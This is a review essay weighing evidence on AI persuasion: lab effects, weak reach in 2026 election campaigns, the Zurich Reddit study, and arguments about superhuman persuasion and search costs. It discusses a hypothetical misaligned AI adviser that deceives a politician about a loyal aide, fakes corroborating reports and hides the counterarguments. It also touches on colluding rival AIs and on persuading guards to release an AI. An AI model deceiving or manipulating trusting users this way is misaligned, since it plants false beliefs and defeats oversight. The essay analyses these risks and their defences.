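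Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they kept the stakes low, with invented funds, invented supplements and bonuses of a few dollars. They could make the AI more aggressive only with simulated people. In those conversations, 64.5% of the manipulative version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, about twice the share with real people, though part of the difference may be that simulated people talk differently.

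No ethics board would approve a study in which an AI threatens to expose someone's secret, turns them against their family, or courts them for months and then asks for their savings. The finding that manipulative tactics add little to honest argument therefore applies to short chats with consenting strangers about small decisions. It is a poor guide to romance fraud, where the swindler has no honest case to make.

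The failure of MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control program, suggests that tactics too cruel to test ethically are not necessarily powerful. But the CIA had nothing like a patient AI companion that someone chooses to talk to every day.

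## Why large laboratory effects shrink in everyday life

Researchers who test AI persuasion pay people to take part, so the AI always has someone to talk to. Campaigns and propagandists have to find their own audience, and most people ignore them. Those who do listen may soon forget what they heard, or hear the opposite from someone else. An AI that beats champion debaters in an experiment can therefore have almost no effect on an election.

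### From targets to lasting changes

A persuader's average effect on all the people it targets is roughly

average effect = reach × engagement × effect per conversation × durability

Reach is the share of targets who are reached, and engagement is the share of those people who go on to have a proper conversation. Because the formula multiplies four numbers, one very small number makes the result small, however persuasive the AI is. Rival persuaders can reduce any of the four by crowding out the message, answering it or wearing down its effect afterwards.

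Tadepalli describes a campaign that used a chatbot to text voters before the 2026 American midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, a figure that covers both reach and engagement. Suppose they all had a full conversation that worked as well as those in the contest with debaters, where the AI's effect was 12.9 points at once and 1.9 points five to ten months later. The average effect per targeted voter would be

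0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points at once

0.017 × 1.9 ≈ 0.03 points months later

Even this is generous, because only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The last row of the table assumes that 15% of them had a conversation like those in the experiment and that the rest were unaffected.

| Who has a full conversation | Average effect at once | Average effect months later |
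|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as in an experiment | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| The 1.7% who reply | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 15% of those who reply | 0.03 | 0.005 |

These are points on a scale of agreement with a policy, and a small shift on that scale may not change how someone votes.

### What an audience costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both how well a chatbot persuades people and how hard it is to get them to talk to one. In their first experiment, 5,198 people each either watched an unrelated video, chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or watched a teacher argue that unauthorised immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, but the effect fell to about 5 points five weeks later. In a second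 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

The chatbots may have done no better than videos because they gave people so little information. The researchers had told them to build rapport and use simple language, as in deep canvassing, and the chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 300 words in a single message.

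Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people through adverts on Meta's platforms. When they offered a dollar for a chat, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If those conversations worked as well as the ones in the experiment, the average effect on people who saw the advert was about 0.12 points immediately afterwards and 0.04 points a month later.

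The researchers also estimated the cost of winning one lasting supporter by each method. They call such a supporter a vote, although they measured support for a policy.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta adverts | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta adverts paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, members of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
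| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot appears to cost less per vote than the video because Chen and colleagues assumed that only the video's effect would shrink outside the study. They asked 12 experts how much of that effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns usually have so little effect. They assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect, even though people who came through Meta engaged with it less than the survey panel did. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

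Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active American members. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or one vote for every 2,300 people who saw it.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent heavily on AI adverts in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 adverts that used AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. The researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for signs of AI themselves, so they must have missed many. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the total was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024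 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the adverts.

Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), won his Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

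Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls through a late swing that pollsters partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one, because a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. Without the adverts, Republicans might have lost by slightly more, and any voters they won over early would already have shown up in the polls.

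The adverts are also a poor test of AI persuasion, because a video made with AI is still an advert, not a conversation like those in the experiments. Ordinary adverts barely move voters, and there is no obvious reason for AI-made pictures to change that.

Deepfakes might work differently, by making a candidate look bad. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that viewers may keep a bad feeling about someone even when they know the video is fake. This is plausible, but Talarico's victory suggests that any lasting feeling isn't always strong enough to decide a race.

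### Chatbots that text voters

Chatbots that text voters are closer to the experiments, because they hold conversations. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes how a group supporting Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the court, used one in April 2026 to contact voters it had identified as undecided. Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the chatbot helped.

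NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* gives figures from Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting. A partner at the firm said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange at least ten texts. The firm's totals suggest a lower rate, about one conversation per hundred texts, though many people may have received several texts.

| Attempt | People or texts | Replies or conversations | Share |
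|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm campaign described by Tadepalli | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Wisconsin court election | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, first half of 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% of texts |
| Paid Meta advert by Chen and colleagues | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |

The rates are all tiny, and they are very similar for such different attempts. Political texts have a bad reputation. One Ohio woman told NPR that she gets up to five a day and can't tell who sends them. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democratic campaigns use technology, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Competition between campaigns had already made texting less effective before the chatbots arrived.

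Nobody seems to have published how far these conversations changed people's minds. A campaign could text a random half of its list and survey everyone afterwards, but if answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, it would need to survey nearly 600,000 people to detect an average effect of 0.22 points. It would do much better to wait until people replied, then randomly give half of them a neutral conversation. With 10,000 people, an effect of 12.9 points would be easy to detect, and even one point might just be detectable. Researchers tested doorstep canvassing this way, and any of these firms could do the same.

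### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than campaigns, but some of their operations have spread little even with AI. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts to real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

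AI had made it cheaper for these operations to write posts, but it hadn't made people want to read them. Because hardly anyone saw the posts, the operations are weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. The first report is also more than two years old and covers only operations OpenAI caught. More skilful ones might have stayed hidden, although an operation with a large audience is more likely to attract investigators.

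Tadepalli also mentions that a watchdog called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that such accounts change anyone's mind. That is a reasonable guess about one anonymous post, but hundreds of accounts might influence people more like the unanimous group in Asch's experiments.

### The Reddit experiment

The best evidence of AI persuading people outside a laboratory is a covert experiment by University of Zurich researchers on the forum r/ChangeMyView. Their AI accounts were better at changing minds than almost all of the forum's users. But people who post there are inviting others to argue with them, so the researchers didn't have to find an audience. The experiment therefore measured the effect per conversation among unusually open-minded people, and it provides very little evidence about whether an AI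 could get anyone else to listen.

The experiment was unethical mainly because nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators learned of the study only after the researchers had run it. According to Linch, the AI posed as a rape victim and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Rape survivors may have read the supposed victim's comments and trusted them because of what the writer claimed to have been through.

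In the researchers' defence, the users had asked to have their views challenged, and the public has an interest in knowing what covert AI can do. But the users had not agreed to be lied to about who was arguing with them.

Linch agrees that the study was unfair to the users but thinks this made it more realistic, because real manipulators won't follow ethical rules either. That is a fair point about the lies, but the forum was still unusual because its users had asked to be persuaded, and a manipulator can rarely count on finding such people.

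### Weak persuaders or missing audiences

Tadepalli, Simon and Linch all accept that AI persuades well in experiments, but they give different explanations for its small influence elsewhere. Tadepalli sees no sign of AI persuasion in elections or on social media, and thinks experiments make persuasion too easy. A canvasser has to keep people from closing the door, while participants in an experiment have agreed to listen, which suggests to Tadepalli that they don't hold their views very strongly.

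Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. There is strong evidence that attention is hard to get. The claim about existing views needs qualifying, since people who began opposed to a policy moved further than average in the British experiments. However, they had more room to move, and disliking an unfamiliar policy is a much weaker commitment than supporting a party for twenty years.

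Linch goes further and treats AI's small impact as a reason to rank its ability below the typical professional's. But a lack of listeners is no evidence that AI argues badly. It counts against AI only because Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention, which the best human persuaders do well. By that definition, a chatbot that 98% of people ignore is failing at part of persuasion.

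### Why the missing evidence proves little

Secrecy could conceal AI influence that shifts an election by a fraction of a percentage point, but an AI that could swing elections by 10 points would leave a pattern in the results, even if nobody knew the cause. Firms that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients don't want publicity. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* points out that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to be neglecting data while it was quietly using Cambridge Analytica, and adds that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. The Cambridge Analytica example shows that a campaign can hide its methods, but not that those methods worked.

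Few campaigns have tried hard to persuade voters with AI, either. Convos, which built the Wisconsin chatbot, had worked on only 10 campaigns by the end of 2025. Its co-founder told Wisconsin Public Radio that the chatbot differed from ChatGPT and relied only on data from the group that ran it, so it may have been much weaker than the models in the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use AI texts to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. So the campaigns' efforts in the midterms were cautious first attempts. Better attempts would still need people to reply, and getting replies is what AI has improved least.

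The best reply to the sceptics is that many people now start conversations with AI themselves, without being texted or paid to do so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat.

If, hypothetically, one voter in ten asked a chatbot for advice and it moved them by 12.9 points, the average effect on all voters would be about 1.3 points, six times the effect of the texting campaign. If they asked the night before the election, the effect would only need to last until they voted. People who ask are probably undecided, and they may treat the answer as neutral.

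But outside campaigns don't control what the chatbot tells people. They can try to influence its sources. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that urged campaigns to explain their candidates' positions on their websites, because chatbots use those pages in their answers. The study also found that chatbots often cite YouTube clips of old interviews. Through these sources, a campaign can have some influence over the facts in an answer, but much less than it would have with its own chatbot.

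The companies that build chatbots have an audience and control the instructions, so the difficulty of reaching people limits them least. Even they would have to wait for the right subject to come up, as the eight-week experiment with a quietly persuasive assistant showed. A company that slanted its answers on elections would also risk discovery, because anyone can ask the same question and compare the replies, though a slant that appeared only for certain users would be much harder to catch.

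## The arguments for and against large unused headroom

No experiment can find the most that a persuader could achieve, so the case for large headroom rests partly on argument. People who debate "superhuman persuasion" often have different claims in mind:

- AI can do somewhat better than the best humans at a given task.
- AI can gain far more influence through long contact and earned trust than in a single conversation.
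- AI can override a wary person's judgement in a short exchange.

Evidence that AI can win a typed debate is little reason to believe that it could talk a suspicious guard into opening a door, so the two claims need separate arguments.

### Beating the best humans by a margin

In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, and the AI averaged 4 points more. The researchers estimated a less than 0.1% chance that another person from any of these groups would beat the AI. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more factual claims but made them only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

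These groups may not have included the best human persuaders. Jones and Bergen also point out that industries and academic fields have long worked to refine persuasion, so AI might not improve on the best messages people can already write. This objection is stronger for slogans than for conversations. Advertisers and campaigns mostly refine messages that reach millions of people unchanged, and they are poor at predicting which ones will work. Call centres do refine their conversations, but no salesperson can recall as many facts on as many subjects as an AI can.

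The AI's lead may also depend on the debates being typed. The coached debaters produced about 32 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. People speak at around 150 words a minute, and an AI on the telephone would have to slow down to a similar rate to be understood. Since the lead vanished when the researchers slowed the AI down, it might vanish in a phone call too. But the slowed AI still tied with champions, and it could hold a million such conversations at once, which would greatly increase its reach, though it wouldn't be evidence of headroom.

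The LessWrong essay *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that a small lead in persuasion could matter a great deal, because an AI seeking power could back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It reasons that since Lenin and Hitler took over countries, an AI could help somebody else do so. It also reports an objection from the author's friend that society learns to resist new tricks, whereas a computer program stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. Jones and Bergen add that AI messages on opposite sides of an argument might cancel out.

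Rivals can cancel a small lead if they have similar tools and can reach the same people. Two parties in an election often can, but a fraud victim usually hears only from the fraudster. The dictators are weak evidence. They relied on violence and organisation as well as persuasion, and we remember them because they succeeded, while most people with similar ambitions failed.

### Long contact and earned trust

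Barnes made an early argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* that long contact could make an AI influential. Human persuaders have too little time to spend on each person. A canvasser, for example, has ten minutes with a voter. An AI could spend as many hours with everyone as a spouse does, so it might be very influential even if it were no better at persuasion than a person.

Barnes defined two levels of ability, one of which comes in two forms, and estimated how likely each was.

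| Ability | What would count | Barnes's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | People know that an AI character may lie to them and show them fake videos. They talk to it for as long as they like, and half of them then trust it above other sources for the next few days. | 15% |
| Moderately competent persuasion: companion | After some months, half of users have an emotional bond with the AI. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its controller chooses the opinions. | 30% |
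| Moderately competent persuasion: assistant | Half of users expect better advice from the AI than from friends on questions they can't check. They let it filter much of their information and find it hard to switch to another product. | 30% |

Each figure is the probability that about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in AI, would make the ability possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up" and thought the technology might take five to ten years, or until 2026 to 2031.

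Some of what the two moderate definitions describe has since happened. Some people form bonds with companion apps, and many ask chatbots for advice. A five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But nobody has shown that a companion changes its users' opinions as much as a partner would, or that half of users let an assistant filter most of what they read. Nobody seems to have run the test for highly competent persuasion either. It is too early to say whether the forecasts were good.

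The comparison with a spouse is also flawed. Married people often agree because they chose someone similar, or because they share an income, a town and a group of friends, so their agreement doesn't show how much either has persuaded the other. A spouse can also threaten to leave, and losing a spouse matters much more than losing a chatbot. But the AI is never busy or tired, and it can remember every conversation.

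Even if an AI influenced someone as much as a charismatic spouse does, it would only have matched what a human can do with that length of contact. The new danger would be that one company could have this influence over millions of people and give them all the same opinions.

### Whether influence builds up

Long contact matters most if its effects accumulate faster than they fade. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by *a* points, and a share *f* of the accumulated movement survives until the next one. The total then levels off at

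total movement = *a* ÷ (1 − *f*)

In the 2025 British experiments, roughly 40% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 80% of it remained from one week to the next. A weekly conversation that added 1 point would then move someone by up to 5 points in total, while a monthly one would move them by less than 2. Barnes similarly argues that a persuader doesn't have to change anyone permanently if people trust it enough to return before the effect wears off.

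In the eight-week experiment with a quietly persuasive assistant, Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week and found no such build-up in the effect. They also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the assistant's effect on them was no larger.

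That is evidence against a very strong cumulative effect, but the dose was tiny. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the single open argument. With so few mentions, most of each one's effect could have faded before the next.

The timing of the effect fits this explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that the assistant moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations overall, and by 0.14 among those whose conversations had given it an opening in the last 24 hours. But people's own behaviour put them in that group, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who hadn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

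A company could push harder, but its users might notice. People found even this restrained assistant slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The company would also have to wait for the right subject to come up. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for one week in September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only one conversation in 10,000. Work and money come up more often, so an assistant would have more chances to steer people's spending than their votes.

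### An adviser that need not argue

A trusted AI may not have to persuade anyone in the usual sense. A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that it is a mistake to imagine such an AI as a salesman, because people do better by believing an adviser that is nearly always right, and they have no particular reason to doubt the one statement that is a lie. The essay is about future systems that outperform people at every job done remotely. It suggests that these systems could convince people of things slightly outside what they would normally accept, but probably not that one plus one is three.

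The essay's main example is a busy politician whose AI reports that a loyal, longtime aide is secretly undermining him. The AI has earned his trust. When he once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over the next month, other evidence seems to confirm the accusation. A think tank publishes a report criticising the aide's advice, and voters write in to demand what the aide opposed. But AI wrote much of this material too. When the politician asks for the case in the aide's favour, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

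A simple calculation shows why it could be reasonable for him to believe the lie. Suppose 2% of aides are disloyal, and the AI accuses 90% of those who are and 1% of those who aren't. The chance that an accused aide is disloyal is then

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

The table shows how much the answer depends on things he can't easily see.

| What the politician learns | Chance that the aide is disloyal |
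|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| The AI accuses the aide | 65% |
| The AI accuses the aide, but would accuse 5% of loyal aides | 27% |
| A second report repeats the accusation, and he thinks it is independent | 99% |
| An equally accurate, independent AI examines the aide and finds nothing | 16% |

The AI's record on bills and budgets doesn't show how often it would accuse a loyal aide who stood in its way, so the politician could reason correctly from that record and still be badly wrong about the aide. He could also mistake copies of one claim for accounts from separate witnesses.

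A rival AI could help a great deal, as the last row shows. But it needs access to the evidence and a reason to expose the lie, and the politician has to listen. The essay warns that rival AIs might collude, or that nobody would set one up to check the other. If they did disagree, the politician might distrust both, pick a favourite or put the disagreement down to an ordinary mistake. The essay also predicts that people who distrust their AI will lose out to those who act quickly on AI advice. That is a good argument against checking everything, but not against checking a rare decision that would be hard to undo. Before dismissing the aide, the politician could speak to him and have someone read the original documents.

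Asking the same AI to defend its answer is a much poorer check. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG, who tried to check a language model's output as they worked. The model responded by defending its suggestions more forcefully, even when the suggestions were wrong.

A sceptic commenting on the essay about misaligned AIs argues that politicians already depend on technical advisers who have their own agendas and may exaggerate threats in their field. These advisers have some influence, but democracies have survived them. The author answers that no human adviser could influence so many decision-makers at once, or summarise most of the documents they would use to check the advice. The sceptic grants that leaders may eventually be unable to follow the issues at all, but would call that deference to competence rather than persuasion. The distinction matters for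 choosing a remedy, but an adviser that uses people's trust to plant a false belief is still manipulating them, even if it offers few arguments.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a good record makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer without an argument, but that most people still don't accept it. In the experiment where an AI was first right or wrong four times, Jones and colleagues gave some participants only a statement of the AI's recommended answer instead of a conversation. Among participants who had seen the AI give correct advice, the statement alone persuaded 25% to accept a wrong answer, compared with 67% for the conversation. Among those who had seen it give wrong advice, the statement alone persuaded only 6%.

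The politician might be easier to convince than those students, who were very sure of their own answers and had seen only four examples of the AI's advice. He has months of good advice to go on and may have no firm view about the aide. Jones and colleagues also found that AI gets more credit for a good record than people do. In a later experiment, an AI that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% if it had been right only twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. A good record may have helped the humans less because they often explained correct answers badly.

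People sometimes believe AI without any persuasion. Another comment on the essay describes how British police banned an Israeli football club's fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit to Britain that an AI had made up. The mistake became public, and the local police chief resigned. Outsiders can uncover such errors when they have a reason to look, but a private decision about an aide might never get that scrutiny.

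### Overriding a wary person

It would be much harder for an AI to override the judgement of someone who knows it may be lying, intends to resist and talks to it for only a few minutes. Barnes's definition of highly competent persuasion is close to this, but it doesn't limit the length of the conversation.

Two pieces of evidence that people often mention are weak. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence, but he gave no definition or evidence. In the AI-box role-plays that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, one person plays an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk another into letting it out. Yudkowsky won some games and lost others, but he kept the conversations secret, and the players knew that no real AI would escape. The games are also no evidence of superhuman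 ability, because a human played the AI.

A more serious argument for large headroom is that people have tried only a tiny fraction of the messages they could send. If a writer had ten plausible choices for each word of a 100-word message, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system that learned from the results of its attempts might find one that influences people in ways nobody has thought of.

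Most of those messages would be paraphrases of each other, though, so the benefit of searching through them depends on how much their effects vary. If the effects follow a bell curve, a wider search has diminishing returns, as it does when an AI chooses between replies. The best of a million messages should be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of a billion only about 6.1. A search can find something extraordinary only if a few rare messages have effects far outside the normal range. Supernormal stimuli make this conceivable, but the evolutionary argument makes it less likely that any one message would work on nearly everybody.

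Barnes offers one reason to think people can become convinced of almost anything. After certain kinds of brain damage, some people believe that impostors have replaced their families, whatever the evidence. But brain damage tends to produce a few characteristic delusions, and a persuader would find it much harder to give someone a chosen delusion. Barnes speculates that beliefs about whom to trust may be unusually easy to change, which might help explain cults. Even if that is right, cult recruiters fail with nearly everyone they approach, even though they have much longer than a few minutes.

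### The cost of finding the right words

A search also needs feedback. Barnes calculated that $100 million could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, after which they would report their opinions. People's answers are noisy, so testing each message takes many chats. If the change in a person's opinion has a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 6,300 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two messages. The whole budget could then test fewer than 5,000 messages.

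Lasting effects would be far harder to measure. In the contest with debaters, only 14% of the AI's effect remained months later. If a one-point difference between messages shrank in the same way, detecting it would take about 50 times as many people, and 30 million chats would be enough to test fewer than 100 messages. In a comment on *slightly super persuasion will do*, one reader expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, partly because mathematical answers are much easier to check.

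A machine can learn from one conversation what is likely to work in another, so it doesn't need to test every message separately. The reward model in the British experiments learned this way from about 56,000 conversations, though it helped weaker models more than the best ones. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their contest, partly because conversations labelled with their results could help someone train a persuasive AI.

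Another comment on the LessWrong essay suggests simulating the target, trying many arguments on the simulation and using the one that works best. The AI could then get feedback without testing each argument on the real person, but it might learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained lost nearly a quarter of its advantage when it moved from simulated players to real ones, even though it was only steering a choice between two squares. Simulating how someone would respond to a stranger asking for a password would require data on people in that position, but most persuasion experiments involve volunteers with little to lose.

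Even an accurate simulation could not predict one person perfectly, because someone's response to a message also depends on temporary circumstances, such as how they slept or what a friend told them that morning. Suppose people saw the same message on two different days, forgetting it in between, and their responses on the two days had a correlation of 0.5. Knowing everything stable about them would then predict their response on a given day with a correlation of at most √0.5, or about 0.71. The persuader can partly compensate by watching how they react and adjusting its approach, as a good salesperson does. But in a short exchange it has little time to recover from a mistake, and a wary person can leave.

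This limit matters less to a persuader who can choose among many targets. If an AI had a 5% chance of persuading each guard, and could approach 100 guards separately without them warning each other, it would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding with at least one. An organisation that relies on every employee to resist manipulation could therefore be insecure even if most people are very hard to override. It could protect itself by requiring two people to agree, or by having staff report suspicious approaches.

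Direct evidence on wary people is limited, but it mostly counts against the idea that an AI could be irresistible. Jones and colleagues ran an experiment with students who were very confident in their answers, and across all the conversations, AI talked 42% of them out of a correct answer. But being sure of an answer is different from distrusting the adviser. The students with the most reason for distrust had just seen the AI get four answers wrong. Of these, 21% changed their answer, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from the small share who would have done so anyway.

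Simple warnings can help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group also learned the AI's specific motives. The paper reports that the intervention gave people some protection. Labels that only identify an AI as the author don't seem to help, so knowing that somebody is trying to influence you may matter more than knowing that a machine wrote the words.

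### What would change the assessment

Some of the disagreements could be settled, or at least narrowed, by better experiments.

| Claim | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats the best humans by a margin | AI outsells leading salespeople over the telephone, with customers spending their own money | Skilled humans match it whenever they can speak aloud or use prepared text |
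| Long contact and trust add far more | The effect of a persuasive companion keeps growing for a year and exceeds that of a single open argument | The effect levels off within weeks despite frequent persuasion, or users leave once the AI starts pushing a view |
| AI overrides a wary person in a short exchange | People who expect lies and stand to lose real money give in to AI far more often than to skilled humans | AI that has trained on wary people hardly improves, and a warning or a short pause removes most of its effect |

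The argument about trusted advisers needs a different test. Researchers could give a reliable assistant to professionals who have agreed to be tested without warning. After several months, the assistant would give bad advice on one realistic but harmless decision. If most people acted on it without checking, even when a rival AI disagreed, the politician's case would look much more plausible. If they checked the unusual advice and caught the error, an assistant's record of good advice would be less dangerous than the essay suggests.

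To test how well AI can manipulate wary people, researchers could give volunteers £100 to keep unless they agree to hand it back within 15 minutes. The researchers would warn everyone to expect lies, then randomly assign each volunteer to an AI or a practised human persuader. The money would give people a reason to resist, and the human group would show how often a skilled person can overcome that resistance. The rules would have to ban bribes and threats, because an AI could otherwise win by offering £200, which would not demonstrate any skill at manipulation.
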